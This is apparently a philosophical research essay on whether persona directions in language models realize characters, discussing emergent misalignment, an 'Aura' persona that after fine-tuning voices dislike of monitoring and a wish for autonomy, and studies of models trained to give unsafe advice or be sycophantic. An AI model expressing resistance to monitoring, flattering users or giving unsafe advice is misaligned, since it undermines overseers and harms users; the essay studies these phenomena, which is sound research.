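According to the second hypothesis, persona space has few dimensions. The evidence is an analysis of the 275 roles in *The Assistant Axis* that looked for the directions along which the roles differ most. Four directions account for 70% of the variance between roles in Gemma, eight in Qwen and nineteen in Llama, although the models' activations have thousands of dimensions. The leading direction is very similar in all three models and runs from Assistant-like roles to fantastical ones. The second runs from "swarm" and "hive" to "teenager" in Qwen and Llama, but from chefs and bartenders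 to theorists in Gemma. Beckmann and Butlin call this evidence promising but limited, since it comes from one study. Averaging each role's replies also hides any variation within a role.

The third hypothesis is that persona space contains stable regions that models tend to enter and stay in. Beckmann and Butlin propose three: the Assistant, an evil persona and Aura. Training on bad medical advice and training on dangerous advice about extreme sports shift models in highly similar directions, and a model that has turned evil during a conversation is hard to bring back. The evidence for Aura is that fine-tuning a model on just 600 short exchanges in which it claims to be conscious also made it express a dislike of monitoring and a desire for autonomy. These results suggest that models tend toward certain regions. They don't show that the regions have boundaries, which the hypothesis also requires,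 because a persona space with only gentle slopes could produce the same results.

If the hypotheses are right, a character's powers are whatever the model can do, across contexts, while it stays in the character's region. These powers would include things nobody would write into a description, such as an evil persona's choice of dinner guests. Specifying powers this way would also distinguish a deep character from a shallow one, since the Assistant playing Voldemort refuses harmful requests, while a model more deeply induced to be Voldemort does not.

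But if we use a persona direction to define the region, and then list whatever the model does there, we have only listed the feature's powers and called them the character's. We have to identify the region by how unsteered models reach it, in conversation or through training. The list would also be much too long, because an evil persona can do long division and conjugate French verbs. We need some way to remove the powers that don't belong to any particular character.

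### Keeping what the routes share and removing what opposites share

A fifth method tries to do this. It is a proposal that no published study seems to have tested. One brings out the same character by prompting, by fine-tuning and by steering, and keeps only the powers that appear all three times. One then does the same for an opposite character and removes whatever the two have in common:

powers(character) = (P ∩ T ∩ S) − (P′ ∩ T′ ∩ S′)

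P, T and S are the sets of powers that appear under prompting, training and steering, and P′, T′ and S′ are the corresponding sets for the opposite character. Here is an invented example:

| Route | Flatterer | Blunt critic |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | praise, agree, obey, mention the prompt | find fault, contradict, obey, mention the prompt |
| Fine-tuning on legal questions | praise, agree, obey, cite statutes | find fault, contradict, obey, cite statutes |
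| Steering | praise, agree, obey, ramble | find fault, contradict, obey, ramble |
| Common to all three | praise, agree, obey | find fault, contradict, obey |

"Obey" stands for following formatting instructions more exactly, the kind of effect that all ten Big Five personas shared. The first step removes the effects specific to each route, which are mentioning the prompt, citing statutes and rambling. The second removes "obey", because the critic has it too. This leaves the flatterer with {praise, agree}, as we would hope.

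Unfortunately, the formula has the original problem built into it. Whatever survives the first step is, by construction, something that steering produces. The feature will therefore have every power on the list, and the condition cannot fail. If the prompted and fine-tuned versions of Marie Curie both recount her life and the steered version does not, the method simply deletes her life story from her powers. To test a feature, one should leave steering out of the list and save it for the comparison:

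powers(character) = (P ∩ T) − (P′ ∩ T′)

Even these three routes may not be fully independent. Beckmann and Butlin note that a simple kind of fine-tuning can result in a fixed vector being added to the residual stream on every pass, which is equivalent to steering if the vector lies along a persona direction. The three-route version is still useful to someone who already believes that a direction realizes *some* character and wants to know which one.

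The method can also leave accidental effects on the list. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), steering a Qwen model toward one behaviour never produced a second, unrelated one at any layer or strength tested. After fine-tuning had linked the two behaviours, steering toward the first also produced the second. If a flatterer's training had linked flattery to recommending a certain brand of tea, prompting, further training and steering might all produce the recommendation. The blunt critic would not make it, so it would stay on the list. Repeating the procedure on models with different training histories would remove it, but not accidental effects that many models have picked up from the same books and websites.

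The opposite fault is more serious, because real powers disappear. Take a con artist and an honest fundraiser:

powers(con artist) = {win trust, lie, ask for money}

powers(fundraiser) = {win trust, tell the truth, ask for money}

Subtraction leaves the con artist with only {lie}, but a con artist also needs to be able to win people's trust. The preference direction in Gemma raises the same problem, since it seemed to strengthen both evil and contrarian characters. Being able to express one's own preferences more strongly may be a genuine power that very different characters share.

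Describing powers more finely would keep the con artist's real powers on the list, but it would keep general side effects too. The power to win trust *by lying* would stay because the fundraiser doesn't have it. A flatterer's power to write long replies *full of praise* would also stay, because a long-winded critic fills long replies with complaints.

Another remedy is to replace the opposite character with a neutral comparison. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares personas in medicine, finance, sports and code, and uses contrasts of style and topic as controls. Similarly, we could remove from the con artist's list only the effects that a change of style or topic also produces. Winning trust would probably stay on the list. However, the same rule would remove the accent from a pirate's list, and the accent may be most of what defines that character.

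### Do prompting, fine-tuning and steering produce the same character?

The fifth method assumes that the different routes lead to one character. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, provide some of the best evidence on fine-tuning. They trained five models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on others, such as home repairs. They did the same with sycophancy. When training could change every layer, the two rates followed a regular pattern:

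z(other subject) ≈ a + b × z(training subject)

Here z turns a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 16% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. If a is −1 and b is 0.5, for example, a model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time will give unsafe repair advice about 16% of the time. If the medical rate rises to 84%, the repair rate rises to about 31%. For each pair of subjects, roughly the same line fitted models of different sizes and families. One would expect this if training strengthened a single underlying character.

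The pattern changed when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three layers at a time. For medicine and home repairs, the slope b was 0.63 when they trained the earliest layers and 0.37 when they trained the last. A model trained in its last layers can therefore learn to give dangerous medical advice while still giving mostly sensible advice about repairs. Steering one of the models at different depths did not reproduce this trend, so training and steering don't spread unsafe behaviour in the same way. Models that learned sycophancy on one subject were about as sycophantic on new subjects, whichever layers the team trained.

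Cheng (2026), in *Persona Without Substrate*, argues that researchers have no right to assume that a persona direction means the same thing under prompting, fine-tuning and steering. Experiments on Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B gave four reasons:

- Directions extracted from prompts did not line up with the directions in which fine-tuning moved the models.
- Fine-tuning on fictional personas moved the models along a real persona's direction more strongly than fine-tuning on real personas did.
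- After training on a mixture of personas with contradictory values, a model did not end up halfway between them but was pulled toward an attractor set by its training history, which Cheng identifies with the Assistant Axis.
- Combining personas by adding vectors followed different rules from combining them through training.

Cheng concludes that we should identify what a model represents by both the internal vehicle (such as a vector) and the regime, meaning the route by which the vehicle comes into use.

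The mismatch between directions is weaker evidence than it looks. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona directions very early in a model's pre-training and found that their cosine similarity with the final ones was only about 0.3, an angle of more than 70 degrees. Adding the early directions to the finished chatbot still generally strengthened the intended traits. So two directions can differ widely and still share the relevant causal power. Cheng's result is harder to explain away because it concerns how the personas behave when combined. Even so, two routes could give different results for mixtures but the same result for each character on its own.

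If Cheng is right, "the flatterer" names at least three things, and we would have to check separately whether a given feature realizes each one. The list of powers common to all three would describe a family resemblance, and there might be no character with exactly those powers. By contrast, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* holds that fine-tuning uses persona structure the model already has. The evidence seems to favour different answers for different characters, since sycophancy behaves much like one thing under fine-tuning and unsafe advice does not. Nobody has yet compared all three routes power by power.

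### Is tone part of the character?

Developers treat manner as part of what they build. RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* (2026) describes character training as post-training meant to give a model certain traits, values and manner, and one practical method is removing common phrases such as "Certainly" from the training data. But this may show only how developers use the word "character", which would leave open whether a particular character could survive a change of tone.

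One test is to change the character's tone, hold everything else fixed, and see whether we would still call it the same character. Suppose a chatbot playing a pirate writes, "Good afternoon. Kindly transfer your gold to my vessel." The speaker still robs ships, but a user who had asked for a pirate would think the chatbot had got the character wrong. The pirate robs ships only in the fiction, and most of its real effects, such as making a reader laugh, come from its diction. So tone is part of what makes it this character, and a steering direction that produced a polite pirate would lack one of the character's powers.

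Suppose a user submits a bad poem and the chatbot replies, "Flawless. Publish it." This reply is flattery in only three words, so a flatterer doesn't need the power to produce long replies. A flattery direction that leaves replies short therefore lacks none of the flatterer's powers, and one that lengthens them has a surplus power. A windbag, however, does need the power to produce long replies. We can't classify length or tone as a side effect until we know which character we mean.

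Warmth is harder to classify. Most flatterers are warm, but a butler who coldly tells his employer that his judgement is faultless is still flattering him. Warmth therefore seems typical of flatterers but not necessary. A list of the flatterer's powers could leave warmth out, or it could describe the warm flatterer as a separate, narrower character. Either choice is fine if the experimenter makes it before seeing the results.

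Even the pirate's diction is constitutive of the character only under a fairly general description. A French pirate never says "yer", but shares with the English pirate the power to sound like a seafaring rogue to readers of their own language. Counting telltale English words would not detect this shared power.

### Is making certain words likelier the same power as threatening someone?

Suppose a model playing a gangster writes to a shopkeeper, "Pay by Friday or you will regret it." An engineer could say that a persona feature raised the probability of certain tokens. The shopkeeper would say that somebody made a threat. If these are different powers, and only the gangster has the second, then the feature fails the subset condition however well it produces the words. (The question raises the general doubts about when two powers are the same, but threats add some complications.)

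There is a good case that, on this occasion, the two descriptions pick out one power. Once the words have appeared in that conversation, nothing further has to happen for the shopkeeper to be frightened. If threatening were an extra power that the feature really lacked, the gangster would be strongly emergent on Wilson's view, which is a lot to conclude from a protection racket. It is also easy to see how power over words adds up. Imagine that the threat takes ten tokens, and that the feature raises the probability of each, given the ones before it, from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability of the whole sentence then rises from

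0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 to 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

None of the ten increases is a power to threaten anyone, but exercised in order they come to something very like it.

However, the same words are not always a threat, since they might be a line of film dialogue that the user wants translated. A gangster can also threaten a shopkeeper without them, by saying "Lovely shop. Shame about all the fires round here." By Shoemaker's test, making the original words more likely and threatening someone are therefore different powers. This seems right about *kinds* of power, but it is a weaker objection to Wilson's version of the account, which concerns particular occasions. To satisfy Shoemaker's version, the feature would need a more general power, something like making more likely whatever words would frighten this listener in this conversation.

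A second objection is that a threat needs a speaker who means it. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that a model's outputs would need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that models can't plausibly have those intentions. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, observes that if people produced similar text, we would take them to be acting for reasons, and asks whether we should say the same of models. If the gangster has no intentions, it doesn't threaten anyone in the strict sense, so threatening isn't one of its powers and the feature doesn't need that power to realize it. The gangster can still frighten the shopkeeper, because words can frighten people who merely take them to be meaningful. If the gangster does have intentions, its power to threaten is probably part of a larger power that includes returning on Saturday to ask for the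 money. A feature that produced the threatening sentence but not the later visit would have only part of what the character has.

Both lists must divide powers equally finely, whatever the right view of threats. If one list contains token probabilities and the other contains threats, every power of the character will look missing. But if any effect on a token can count as any act it might contribute to, no power will ever look missing. It is most practical to describe the powers on both lists by their effects on the conversation and its reader, such as getting someone to give in out of fear.

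Experiments can then help us decide how finely to divide powers. The results of Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that giving unsafe medical advice and giving unsafe repair advice are two powers, since training can produce the first with little of the second. Their results give no such reason to divide sycophancy by subject. One could study the gangster similarly, by strengthening the feature and checking whether the remark about fires becomes more likely along with the stock phrases, and whether the model also makes threats in French. If only the stock phrases became more likely, the feature would have the power to promote certain words but not the power to threaten.
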